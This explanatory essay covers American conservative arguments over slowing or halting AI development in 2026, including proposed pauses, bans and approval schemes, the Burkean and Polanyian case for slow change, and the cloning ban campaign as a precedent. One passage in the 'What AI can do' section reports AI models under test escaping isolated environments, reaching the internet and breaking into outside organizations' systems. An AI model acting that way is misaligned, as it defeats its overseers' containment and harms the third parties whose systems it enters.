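# Conservative responses to rapid AI development, including calls to halt or slow it

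## Who is arguing, and what they want stopped or slowed

American conservatives disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should develop. Some think AI is changing work, family life and government faster than people can adjust, and they want officials to slow, restrict or stop it. Others want companies to build it as fast as they can. The disagreement grew in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for an industry-wide slowdown and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed.

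Political labels are a poor guide to who wants AI slowed. On 3 September Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator and self-described democratic socialist, asked for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on machines smarter than any human, as NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reported. Later that month the editors of National Review, which William F. Buckley's *Our Mission Statement* (1955) introduced as standing "athwart history, yelling Stop", doubted the case even for slowing down. They wrote "Color us skeptical" in an editorial quoted in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

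Buckley also wanted a relentless fight against the growth of government, and on AI the two commitments conflict. A conservative who dislikes sudden change has a reason to hold AI back, but the federal government is the body most able to do so.

### Four groups on the right

Social conservatives care most about family, religion and inherited moral norms. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, comes close to their position on AI with an outline of rules to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", a slogan that appears in Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*. The slogan lists groups to protect but sets no limit on how fast companies may build AI.

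National conservatives and populists put nation, borders and workers before free markets. Their best-known voice on AI is Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. According to Compact, he has endorsed partial nationalization of the AI companies, an idea he shares with Bernie Sanders. Both men spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where each attacked the unchecked power of tech "oligarchs", the Hindustan Times reported.

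Free-market conservatives trust competition more than regulators. Bret Swanson, who directs a technology center at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* (2026) that robust competition is often the best regulation and that the ultimate threat is a partnership between government and the biggest AI firms in the name of safety. Like Bannon, he fears a handful of giant companies, but he expects the state to entrench them, whereas Bannon would give it a share in them.

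The tech right consists of investors, founders and their allies who joined the American right and favor fast AI development. They are usually accelerationists, who think companies should develop AI as fast as possible with few restrictions. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the line but disputes the underlying idea that there is a race.

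President Trump has mostly taken the accelerationist side. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) admiringly calls him "the tech accelerationist." The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* contrasts him and much of the Republican party in Congress with Bannon, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. These groups are tendencies, though, and many people belong to more than one. The American Conservative published that essay, which urges humility before so radical a change, and about a month later published an article attacking the slowdown as a gift to Anthropic.

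### What the technical terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a capable person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as AI improves. OpenAI's GPT-2 was a frontier model in 2019, when the company withheld the full version over worries about fake news, impersonation and spam. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) says GPT-2 "looks primitive" today.

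Politicians use these words loosely, which matters once the words go into a bill. Sanders describes superintelligence in his own posts as a mind smarter than any human that could operate beyond human control. The summary of his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines it much more broadly. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the term covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that definition, the ban would also cover AGI. It might even cover something companies already sell. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

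Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) gives another wording, from the version Sanders and his co-sponsor, the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, presented on 23 September. That version covers a system that exceeds human performance across most tasks, or one capable of planning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet the second test without meeting the first.

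Trump uses the word "superintelligence" in yet another sense. At the United Nations on 22 September, he suggested renaming AI "super intelligence". A week later he hosted company leaders at the White House to adopt a "White House Accord on Superintelligence". According to Townhall, they pledged internal controls and voluntary outside audits. The accord uses the word but is not a step toward a ban, so readers who see "superintelligence" in a headline need to check whose usage it is.

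### What AI can do in December 2026

The leading AI models now do work that recently required highly trained people. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was first 17.4 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's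 GPT-6.2 Astra both came out in November and score about equally on a leading index of general capability.

Speed is at issue because AI's abilities have advanced faster than the means of controlling them. In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which Claude models, also under test, had entered the real systems of outside organizations, and MeriTalk lists a similar case at Meta. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, though he added that they might not. Legislatures move more slowly than that, and Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

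### Kinds of restraint, from mildest to strongest

In a slowdown, AI development continues at a deliberately lower pace. Amodei proposed one in September under the title "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Blaze Media, he wants outside evaluators in the companies first, then cooperation between firms in democratic countries, and eventually verifiable deals with China and other authoritarian states. He says he opposes a blanket moratorium, but he does want mandatory regulation in the United States. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation of every American frontier company the most effective method, because it also binds those unwilling to cooperate.

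On 30 November Dario Amodei added a proposal for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces the announcement and attacks it. Rival firms that voluntarily agreed to slow down together would probably need a waiver from antitrust law.

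If models needed government approval before release, an official could refuse to let a company release a finished one. Several weaker arrangements with similar names don't include that power. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the director of the National Security Agency and other officials a role in reviewing "covered frontier models" before release, but the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes the order as a request to companies for access. Swanson complains that the White House went around its own order that same month and imposed export controls on America's leading model, so the accelerationist president has himself held a model back.

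A Senate bill from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal would force developers to submit models to the government for testing. Senate negotiators from both parties are thought to favor letting the government ask a court to block a release. A House bill would let the Commerce Department suspend models that pose an imminent "catastrophic" risk. The drafters define that as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the Hindustan Times. The Sanders–Casar bill goes furthest, barring deployment of any advanced system until federal officials approve it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

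Amodei's November principles also include a power to block, which would extend to training and use inside the company. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, derides the idea as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licenses. Jeremy Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

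Bills that require a "kill switch" are milder than any approval scheme. They would require companies to be able to shut down their models, but would not by themselves stop anyone from building or releasing a model. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed one such bill, and a Democrat and a Republican in the House have proposed another.

A data center moratorium temporarily stops construction of the computing sites on which AI runs. Because it applies to land and buildings, it is the one restraint a town council can impose. James Meigs (2026), in *Don't Snuff Out the Data-Center Boom*, cites a count by the energy analyst Robert Bryce of more than 70 communities that moved to restrict or reject such projects in the first four months of 2026. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month ban, which the governor vetoed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has ordered a moratorium,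 and Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York want a national one. Supporters worry about electricity prices and water as well as AI. The effect on AI is indirect and probably slow, because companies could keep training models in their existing centers.

A pause is a temporary halt to building more capable models, wherever the computers are. People would keep the models they already use. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has no end date. It would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written safety rules, so delays at the department would prolong the pause. Some campaigners prefer the word "freeze". Noah Rothman, who is unsympathetic to them, reports in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (National Review, 2026) that their model is the movement of the late 1970s and 1980s against the buildup of nuclear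 arms. Companies could also halt without a law. Vice President JD Vance said in September that firms "building Frankenstein" should simply stop.

A ban on superintelligence can be permanent or last until stated conditions are met. Sanders and Casar want a permanent one. Under their bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction. Sanders says he modeled the penalties on the laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also outlaw what Casar calls "AI building AI", the recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants to put under a speed limit.

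The order from mild to strong is only rough. A ban on superintelligence carries the heaviest penalties and lasts the longest of these measures, but if superintelligence is defined narrowly, it could leave today's entire industry unaffected. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar told reporters, according to Scripps News. A pause is shorter but would interrupt current work. The measures can also be combined, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, which contains a ban, a pause and an approval scheme.

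### The "AI moratorium" of 2025

In 2025, Trump's budget legislation, the One Big Beautiful Bill, included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Politicians and journalists often called it "the AI moratorium", but it would have halted state laws, not AI development. Such a measure is generally called preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws.

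Conservatives who wanted restraints on AI opposed the 2025 moratorium, which would have paused state regulation of AI, and those who wanted fast development supported it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, refused to vote for what she called "the development of Skynet", the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. A conservative who fought that moratorium may well call for one on data centers in 2026 without having changed their view.

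## Conservative arguments for slow change before AI, 1790 to 1960

Conservatives who want to hold AI back take much of their reasoning from writers who were thinking about bishops, the French Revolution, sheep farming and communism. The usual starting point is Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). Burke drew on Richard Hooker, an English clergyman who wrote two centuries earlier and whose version of the argument is easiest to follow.

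### Who has to justify a change

In the 1590s a group of Puritans wanted to replace the bishops of the Church of England with boards of elders, on the model John Calvin had set up in Geneva, and asked for a public debate. In *Of the Laws of Ecclesiastical Polity*, Richard Hooker was willing to have one on certain conditions. Since the Puritans meant to destroy something in force and bring in something new, Hooker argued, they had to take "the plaintiff's or opponent's part" and prove both that England ought to abolish its existing church government and that it was bound to accept theirs.

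Hooker also set a high standard of proof for disobeying a law. He admitted that public approval makes it only probable that a law is good. But a merely probable argument against the law could not outweigh that approval, because a clever person can find a plausible objection to almost anything. Only a proof that anyone who understood it would have to accept could free people from obeying. Until a proper authority had ruled, he thought, reason and justice favored "that which is in being".

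Hooker gave two reasons for caution about changing customs and laws. First, long experience can confirm a custom whose purpose nobody now remembers, so people should not dismiss customs as "follies and toys" because they can't explain them. Second, even a change for the better does some harm. People obey laws partly because earlier generations approved them and long use has made them feel natural, so overturning one law weakens the hold of the others. If the gain is small, Hooker concluded, "to bear a tolerable sore is better than to venture on a dangerous remedy."

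He also noticed that people find it hard to take back a hasty change. The reformed churches on the continent had each quickly set up their own arrangements and declared them God's permanent law, when they could have adopted them provisionally until a general conference met. Having claimed divine authority, they could not reconsider without embarrassment, so they "became for ever after resolute to maintain" what they had done.

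Hooker still allowed for reform. He was defending a church that had itself broken with Rome within living memory, and he held that people may repeal any human law when they have an urgent cause. He admired the English reformers for abolishing at once whatever they could drop safely, starting with the newest and least needed customs, and leaving others to die out through disuse.

Burke turned this reasoning on the French revolutionaries. He compared a state to an old building that has served its occupants tolerably well for ages, and urged extreme caution on anyone who wanted to pull it down or rebuild it without a tested model. Governing takes more experience than one person can gain in a lifetime, he argued, so people do better to draw on what many generations have learned than on their own reason. In a late 2026 essay that applies Hooker, Burke and Polanyi to AI, Brad Littlejohn turns Burke's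 point into the rule that the innovator bears the burden of proof, because breaking a thing is so much easier than putting it back together. Burke still accepted change, because he thought a state with no means of changing could not preserve itself.

### Oakeshott on innovation

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott extended the argument beyond law and government to innovation of every kind in "On Being Conservative", first given as a lecture at Swansea in 1956. Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher* explains that he treated conservatism as a disposition to prefer "the familiar to the unknown". People with this disposition mostly enjoy what they already have. They believe, in a line quoted in Pulled Quotes' *Michael Oakeshott on being a conservative*, that "a known good is not lightly to be surrendered for an unknown better."

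*Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont'd*, a blog post by Malcolm Pollack (2009), quotes at length the passage by Oakeshott that bears most on technology. Oakeshott argues that the total change is always larger than the change somebody designed. An innovator wants one improvement and gets a whole new situation that includes it. The change is therefore certain to go further than anyone intended and to bring both losses and gains, spread unevenly among the people affected. Whether it will do more good than harm is uncertain. Since loss is certain and gain only possible, Oakeshott says, "the onus of proof" rests with the would-be innovator.

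Oakeshott also considers an innovation safer if it grows out of the existing situation than if it is imposed on it. He thinks a remedy for a specific defect is better than a scheme for general improvement, and far better than a vision of perfection. He would make a change when it is least likely to affect things nobody wanted to alter. He also favors a slow pace, with pauses to look at the consequences so far and adjust. Of everything in the older texts, this advice about pace comes closest to a modern proposal for an AI slowdown.

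Oakeshott's phrase "certain loss and possible gain" makes the innovator's position sound worse than it often is. The certain loss may be trivial, such as having to learn a new tool, while the gain may be large and very likely. Oakeshott's conservative does accept an innovation after looking twice at it, so his decision depends on the size of the gains and losses and the strength of the evidence.

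Delay can also do the most harm to people whom the existing order treats badly. A reader of Pollack's blog made this point, writing that conservatives had resisted the end of slavery, votes for women and civil rights. Pollack replied that he would not defend people who keep resisting a change after careful thought has shown it to be just. His reply is fair, but it leaves open how long the careful thought may take, and the people who judge a wrong to be what Hooker called a "tolerable sore" are usually not the ones suffering from it.

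Oakeshott also saw a narrower role for government than some who now quote him. Later in the same essay he wrote that a person can, without contradiction, be conservative about government and radical about almost everything else. He wanted rulers to act as umpires who enforce settled rules, and he distrusted rulers with projects of their own. Citing him in support of a law against a new technology takes his rule about the onus of proof further than he did.

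### The burden-of-proof argument in steps

Put together, the reasoning that Hooker, Burke and Oakeshott share runs like this:

1. People who live with an institution rely on knowledge that nobody can fully write down. Oakeshott's comparison was with cooking: a recipe book contains some of what a cook knows, and the rest comes only from working in a kitchen. In politics, he wrote in a passage that introduces an extract from Oakeshott's *On Being Conservative*, seamanship consists in using "the resources of a traditional manner of behaviour". A reformer who works from a written description of an institution will therefore miss part of what it does.
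2. Such an institution is easier to break than to rebuild. Because no complete plan of it exists, nobody can restore it by following instructions. People would have to learn it again slowly, if they could do so at all.
3. A mistaken change is therefore likely to cost more than a mistaken delay. So whoever proposes the change must show that it is worth the risk, and those who resist need not prove that it would do harm.

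The first step is strongest for practices that have survived long use under varied conditions. Even then, survival does not prove that a practice is good. A custom may last because it suits powerful people, and Hooker granted that human laws are often full of imperfections.

To place the burden of proof on inventors, conservatives would need an authority with the power to refuse them, and many conservatives do not want that authority to exist. Hooker was writing about church law, which the authorities could keep or repeal after hearing both sides. An inventor who sells a product to willing buyers does not have to make a case to anyone unless the state requires it.

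Hooker's rule protects whatever is already in force. Once a novelty has spread and people have arranged their lives around it, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to remove it. The argument is therefore much more useful to critics of a technology before people adopt it than afterwards.

### What waiting is worth

A constructed example shows when the burden-of-proof argument justifies delay. The numbers are invented and describe no particular technology. Suppose that a change has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 200 that nobody can reverse. Adopting it now is worth

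0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.

Rejecting it forever is worth 0. The change will probably turn out well, and adopting it now is still a bad bet.

Now suppose that people can wait. Waiting costs 2, because they go without the benefits in the meantime, but it gives them a signal, perhaps from a small trial or from a country that went first. The signal is right 80% of the time, whether the change is good or bad, and people adopt the change only if the signal is good. They then adopt a good change with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a bad one slips through with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Waiting is worth

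0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 − 2 = 1.2,

which is better than adopting now and better than refusing forever.

If people can repair most of the damage, so that the loss is only 10, adopting now becomes the better choice. It is worth 9 − 1 = 8, while waiting is worth 7.2 − 0.2 − 2 = 5. Waiting does worse partly because the faulty signal leads people to turn down some good changes. If the loss is much larger than 200, even a favorable signal is not reassuring enough, and the best choice is to refuse forever.

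| Loss if the change goes wrong | Adopt now | Wait for the signal | Never adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 200 | −11 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 300 | −21 | −0.8 | 0 |

With these numbers, waiting is the best choice when the loss is between 47.5 and 260. The burden-of-proof argument therefore depends on irreversibility. It also supports delay more readily than a permanent stop, which needs either an enormous loss or a reason to think nobody would learn anything useful by waiting. With a loss of 200, the signal has to be right about 76% of the time for waiting to be worth anything. At 70%, waiting is worth −1.7, and refusing forever is better.

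Two people who accept the argument can reach opposite conclusions. They may disagree about whether society could undo the damage, how much anyone would learn during a pause, or how much would be lost by pausing. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the loss from it exceeds 3.2.

### Voegelin on politics that promises salvation

Weighing gains against losses does little to persuade people who expect a change to bring paradise. Hooker had already met this problem with the Puritans, who claimed that God had commanded their form of church government, so England had to accept it even if the world "should be clean turned upside down". He called this the greatest danger, because people who think they are carrying out God's will go on to remove everything and everyone in the way. He gave the example of radical reformers abroad who began with fasting and private prayer, hoped to purge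 the earth of evil so that a new world could follow, and eventually burned every book they owned except the Bible.

Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who fled Nazi Austria for the United States, drew on Hooker's portrait of the Puritans in *The New Science of Politics* (1952). In Christian teaching the eschaton, the final fulfillment toward which history moves, lies beyond this world. Voegelin argued that many modern movements had "immanentized" it, moving it inside history and making it something people could build. He found this in communism and Nazism, and in milder form in the liberal faith in progress. His basic objection was that nobody can know history's overall meaning or where it leads, because history is unfinished. People who think they know, he argued, will misread the evidence and treat critics as obstacles.

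National Review later sold buttons with the words "Don't immanentize the eschaton!" Owen Yingling recalls the buttons in a 2025 essay for Compact and applies their warning to technologists who expect AI to bring heaven on earth. He quotes OpenAI head Sam Altman's promise to build a "magic intelligence in the sky".

Voegelin's warning is a good reason to distrust that kind of promise. It applies much less to someone who wants AI for a modest purpose such as reading medical scans. It also does not settle how fast anyone should go, because slow movement toward a perfect society would have troubled Voegelin too.

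### What Buckley wanted stopped

The slogan "athwart history, yelling Stop" comes from Buckley's statement for the launch of National Review, dated 19 November 1955. He seems to have used "history" to mean a course of events that his opponents claimed to know in advance. In the same statement he describes the Communist as having an "inside track to History" and complains that liberal intellectuals, having won over the educated, "simply walked in and started to run things".

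The Claremont Review of Books, looking back on National Review's first fifty years, asked what the slogan had meant, since Buckley and his colleagues did not start with a ready-made platform. The convictions he printed beside the statement give a fairly clear answer. He wanted to stop the growth of government, communism, the power of union monopolies, and enthusiasm for the United Nations and world government. He also opposed the "Social Engineers", who he said sought to adjust mankind to fit "scientific utopias", a complaint close to Voegelin's.

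Buckley did not list machines among his targets, so conservatives who quote him against AI are extending his stance to something new. He called the competitive price system indispensable to "liberty and material progress" and thought that most government activities hampered progress. He even joked, playing on a slogan of the chemical company DuPont, that a good conservative journal was "as necessary to better living as Chemistry". Free-market conservatives can quote the same statement against regulators, which helps explain how the magazine he founded could be skeptical of an AI slowdown in 2026.

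### Hayek's objection and Polanyi's answer

In "Why I Am Not a Conservative", the postscript to his 1960 book *The Constitution of Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek made what he called the "decisive objection" to conservatism, which was that by its nature "it cannot offer an alternative to the direction in which we are moving." Conservatives may slow a trend they dislike, but because they propose no other destination, they are still dragged along by it. Hayek agreed that society needs a brake, but he thought it should first ask where to go, and only then how fast. He called himself a liberal in the old European sense, a defender of individual freedom and limited government.

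Hayek granted that the case for caution is strong when governments change institutions and public policy. But he also objected to conservatives using government power to prevent other changes, or to limit their pace to whatever "appeals to the more timid mind". He thought conservatives were inconsistent about unplanned change. They had taught liberals a good deal about language, law and morals, which developed without anyone designing them, but they admired such development only in the past and lacked the courage to welcome it in their own time.

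The burden-of-proof argument has a serious problem. The institutions whose unwritten knowledge conservatives want to protect came from many earlier innovations, and few of the innovators had to prove their case. A strict rule of proof might have prevented some of the institutions it now protects. A conservative can answer that those changes were mostly small and slow, so people had time to discard the failures. This is a good answer, but it bases the argument on the speed of change instead of the burden of proof.

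The best-known defense of slowing change is *The Great Transformation* (1944), by the Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi. Polanyi was a socialist, but right-wing critics of free-market liberalism, among them Patrick Deneen, regularly cite him, as Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* notes. His example is the English enclosures, in which landlords fenced off common and open land, often to turn cropland into sheep pasture. Enclosure could double or triple the value of land, and the wool trade eventually helped prepare the way for the Industrial Revolution, but enclosure also emptied villages and reduced many farmers to begging. The Crown tried to restrain it from the 1490s to the 1640s. Landlords found ways around the laws, sometimes by plowing a single furrow across a pasture so that it counted as cropland. Enclosure went ahead anyway, and nineteenth-century historians concluded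 that the laws had been useless.

Polanyi argued that the final victory of a trend doesn't prove that efforts to slow it failed, since slowing it may have been their purpose. "The rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction", he wrote, and people can often control the rate even when they can't control the direction. He thought the outcome depends on how fast change happens compared with how fast people can adjust to it.

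Suppose, for illustration, that landlords evict 1,000 families a year for ten years, while towns can find work for only 400 families a year. After ten years, 6,000 families have no work. If the same 10,000 evictions are spread over 25 years, at 400 a year, the towns can absorb everyone. The final result is the same in both cases, but the faster evictions ruin thousands of families along the way.

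Polanyi had his own version of the burden of proof, arguing that if the immediate effect of a change is harmful, then "until proof to the contrary, the final effect is deleterious." He did not accept promises that things will work out in the long run as proof, because they assume a working market that will create new jobs for those who lose their old ones, and Tudor England had no such market.

Karl Polanyi's historical argument is weaker than his principle. He claims that England came through the enclosures without grave damage only because the Crown slowed them to a bearable pace. But he concedes that the laws against enclosure never seem to have obstructed it seriously, and he does not measure how much they slowed it.

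The Crown is also an awkward model for conservatives. Polanyi describes its officials as "anything but conservative in outlook" and says they brought in foreign craftsmen and new techniques, flouted custom and ignored the common law. In his account, it took a strong and innovative central government to protect ordinary people from a change that private owners wanted. Buckley and Hayek feared that kind of government most.

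Law & Liberty notes that Polanyi was not against markets as such and believed that the unregulated market system whose rise he described had already ended by 1944. It adds that slowing economic change has drawbacks, which those who cite him often leave out. *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State* (2025), from CIPS, a research center at the University of Ottawa, discusses Polanyi's account of how rich and poor alike turn to the state for protection from market change and form alliances across ideological lines. The shared platform of Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders in September 2026 fits that description.

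Polanyi's argument is compatible with much of Hayek's objection. Slowing a change does not alter its direction, but if the harm comes from speed, slowing it is what people need. The two men disagree mainly about adjustment. Hayek trusted the "self-regulating forces of the market" to bring it about, even though nobody can foretell how, while Polanyi thought that people could be ruined before it happened. Which of them is right about a given technology depends on evidence, such as how quickly workers who lose their jobs find new ones.

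Hayek's objection still applies when change is heading somewhere bad. Some conservatives make the same complaint about their own side. In The New Atlantis' *Can There Be a Conservative Futurism?*, a conservative critic of the big technology companies complains that the backlash against them has mostly amounted to "We don't want this", with little about what future would be better. The essay proposes one, including internet infrastructure run as a public utility and research into building materials that last. Disraeli, whom Yingling quotes, gave a more modest answer in 1867, saying that change is constant and that what matters is whether it respects a people's manners, customs, laws and traditions. Neither answer would satisfy someone who believes that a technology will do grave harm however slowly it arrives. That person's case for a permanent ban has to rest on the technology itself, because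 slowing it would only postpone the damage.

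## The campaign against human cloning as a precedent, 1997 to 2009

Before AI, the last technology that American conservatives tried to stop outright was human cloning, which they thought wrong however slowly it developed. Their campaign began after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Ian Wilmut's team had replaced the nuclei of 277 sheep's eggs with nuclei from an adult ewe's udder cells. They implanted 29 of the resulting embryos in surrogates and got one lamb, a genetic copy of the ewe.

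The same procedure would probably work in people. President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and gave a national commission 90 days to study the ethics. In June the commission asked Congress to outlaw creating a child by cloning, but only for three to five years. Its members could agree on only one objection, that the technique was still unsafe.

### What Kass claimed for disgust

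Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist at the University of Chicago, wanted a permanent ban on human cloning. He had argued against it since 1967, and he published his best-known case in The New Republic in June 1997. He expanded it into a law review article, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998). There he recounted the debate since Dolly, then turned to the words people were using about human cloning, such as "grotesque" and "revolting".

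"Revulsion is not an argument," Kass wrote, and he granted that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though, he added, not always for the better. He claimed only that in "crucial cases" repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. His examples were father-daughter incest, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, cannibalism, rape and murder. He argued that being unable to fully explain why these acts are wrong is no reason to doubt that they are.

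Kass concluded from this that widespread horror counts as evidence of a violation until somebody rebuts it, so the burden of argument falls on those who call the horror timidity or superstition. This is a version of the burden-of-proof argument, but Kass based it on a shared feeling, whereas Hooker and Burke had based theirs on long-standing practice.

Kass then gave reasons, which people who know only his title tend to miss:

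- A first attempt at cloning would be an experiment on a child who could not consent. Nobody could ethically find out whether the technique was safe.
- A clone would have to live with a genotype that someone else had already lived with. Defenders of cloning replied that a copy of Mel Gibson would not be Mel Gibson, but they also insisted that nobody be cloned without consent. Kass asked what the donor could object to if genes had nothing to do with identity.
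- Parents who have a child in the ordinary way accept whatever child arrives. Parents who clone choose a design, and the maker of a designed thing stands above it as a superior.
- Such parents would expect the child to live up to the original, and Kass called this a form of despotism, even when it was kindly meant.

Better technique could remove much of the first objection but none of the others. Kass therefore thought the commission had based its ban on the weakest argument. Once cloning became safe, the commission's members would have no agreed reason to oppose it.

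A friend asked Kass whether he would defend asexual reproduction as natural if humans had always reproduced that way and someone had just invented sex. Kass answered that human life could not have arisen without sexual reproduction. This avoids the question of whether he valued sexual reproduction for its own sake or because it was what people already had.

He wanted an international ban, or at least an American one. Research on cloned animals could continue, but he opposed making cloned human embryos even for the laboratory, because nobody could control where they went afterwards. He admitted that a ban might fail or be a mistake, but thought it would still force supporters to show what great good only human cloning could bring.

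### Disgust and prejudice

Critics called Kass's idea the "yuck factor". According to BioEdge, they ridiculed it as an attempt to slow progress by appealing to irrational feelings, and the Finnish scholar Jussi Niemelä was still attacking it in the journal *Bioethics* more than a decade later.

The most serious objection to relying on disgust is that it has often supported prejudice. Many white Americans once felt revulsion at marriage between black and white people, and some states banned such marriages until the Supreme Court struck down the bans in 1967. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has argued that majorities have used disgust to degrade Jews, women and gay people. Kass's own essay adds to this worry by listing feminism and the gay rights movement among the changes that had made cloning thinkable.

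Kass had already partly answered this by conceding that repugnance can change and that its critics can win the argument. A later article in The Aquila Report about the trial of Kermit Gosnell, a Philadelphia abortion doctor, describes Kass as still defending repugnance as a deep moral intuition that an overly sophisticated culture takes too lightly.

Kass's reply gives him no way to tell the crucial cases from the prejudices. His further reasons against cloning could distinguish them, but then his case rests mostly on those reasons, and disgust mainly prompts people to look for them. Some of his examples can also be explained without any special wisdom. A philosophy teacher's lecture notes, *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance (1997)*, point out that the horror of rape and murder seems easy to explain. Consensual incest is a much better example for him.

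Kass's method is less unusual than his critics suggest. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2009), also thinks that moral theories should begin with simple concrete cases, and almost any moral theory relies on intuitions somewhere. It also helps Kass that disgust at cloning, unlike disgust at interracial marriage, was aimed at a procedure and harmed no group of living people, though it might have harmed a cloned child once born.

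### The President's Council on Bioethics

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that he would create a council on bioethics, chaired by Kass. Its 18 members included scientists, lawyers and philosophers, and its first subject was cloning. The members distinguished cloning to produce children, which means putting a cloned embryo into a womb, from cloning for research. In research cloning, scientists would take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it, in the hope of growing tissue that a patient's body would not reject.

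The President's Council on Bioethics published its recommendations in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* in July 2002. All 17 voting members wanted a ban on cloning to produce children. On cloning for research, they voted 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium that would lapse unless Congress acted. The seven in the minority wanted to allow the research under regulation.

When the members gave their views on research cloning by itself, seven would have allowed it, seven would have banned it and three wanted a moratorium. The last two groups made up the majority in the 10 to 7 vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006), nine members had backed research without a moratorium at a meeting in June, but two of them later switched to allow more time for discussion. Some members complained that the moratorium had come up at the last minute and that most of the council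 had no ethical objection to the research.

The majority wanted time for scientists to test the idea in animals and to look for methods that did not use cloned embryos. They also argued that a moratorium would give the research's supporters a reason to help write rules for it, which few would do if the work could proceed at once. The minority replied that only research on human cells could settle the uncertainty, and that the delay would harm patients.

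Opponents of the moratorium also warned that scientists would move to countries without one. The majority expected few to leave, since Michigan and Germany had banned all human cloning and still had thriving biotechnology industries. It also argued that a threat to leave was a poor guide to a moral decision.

### Why Congress passed nothing

By then the House had already passed the Human Cloning Prohibition Act, by 265 to 162 on 31 July 2001. The bill made both reproductive and research cloning a crime. Kass had supported an almost identical bill in his testimony, *Preventing a Brave New World*, as the first real chance to control where biotechnology was going. Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered a narrower substitute that banned only cloning meant to start a pregnancy. The House rejected it by 178 to 249, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

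The Senate split almost evenly between a total ban sponsored by Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and a bill that would have outlawed only cloning to produce children. California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans 'Appear Dead' in Senate* reported about 12 undecided senators. Brownback's side could not find the 60 votes it needed and proposed a two-year moratorium instead. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Cloning*, talks collapsed on 12 June 2002 when Brownback refused to have the bills considered without amendments. He then tried to attach a ban on patenting cloned embryos to a terrorism insurance bill, but the Senate blocked it.

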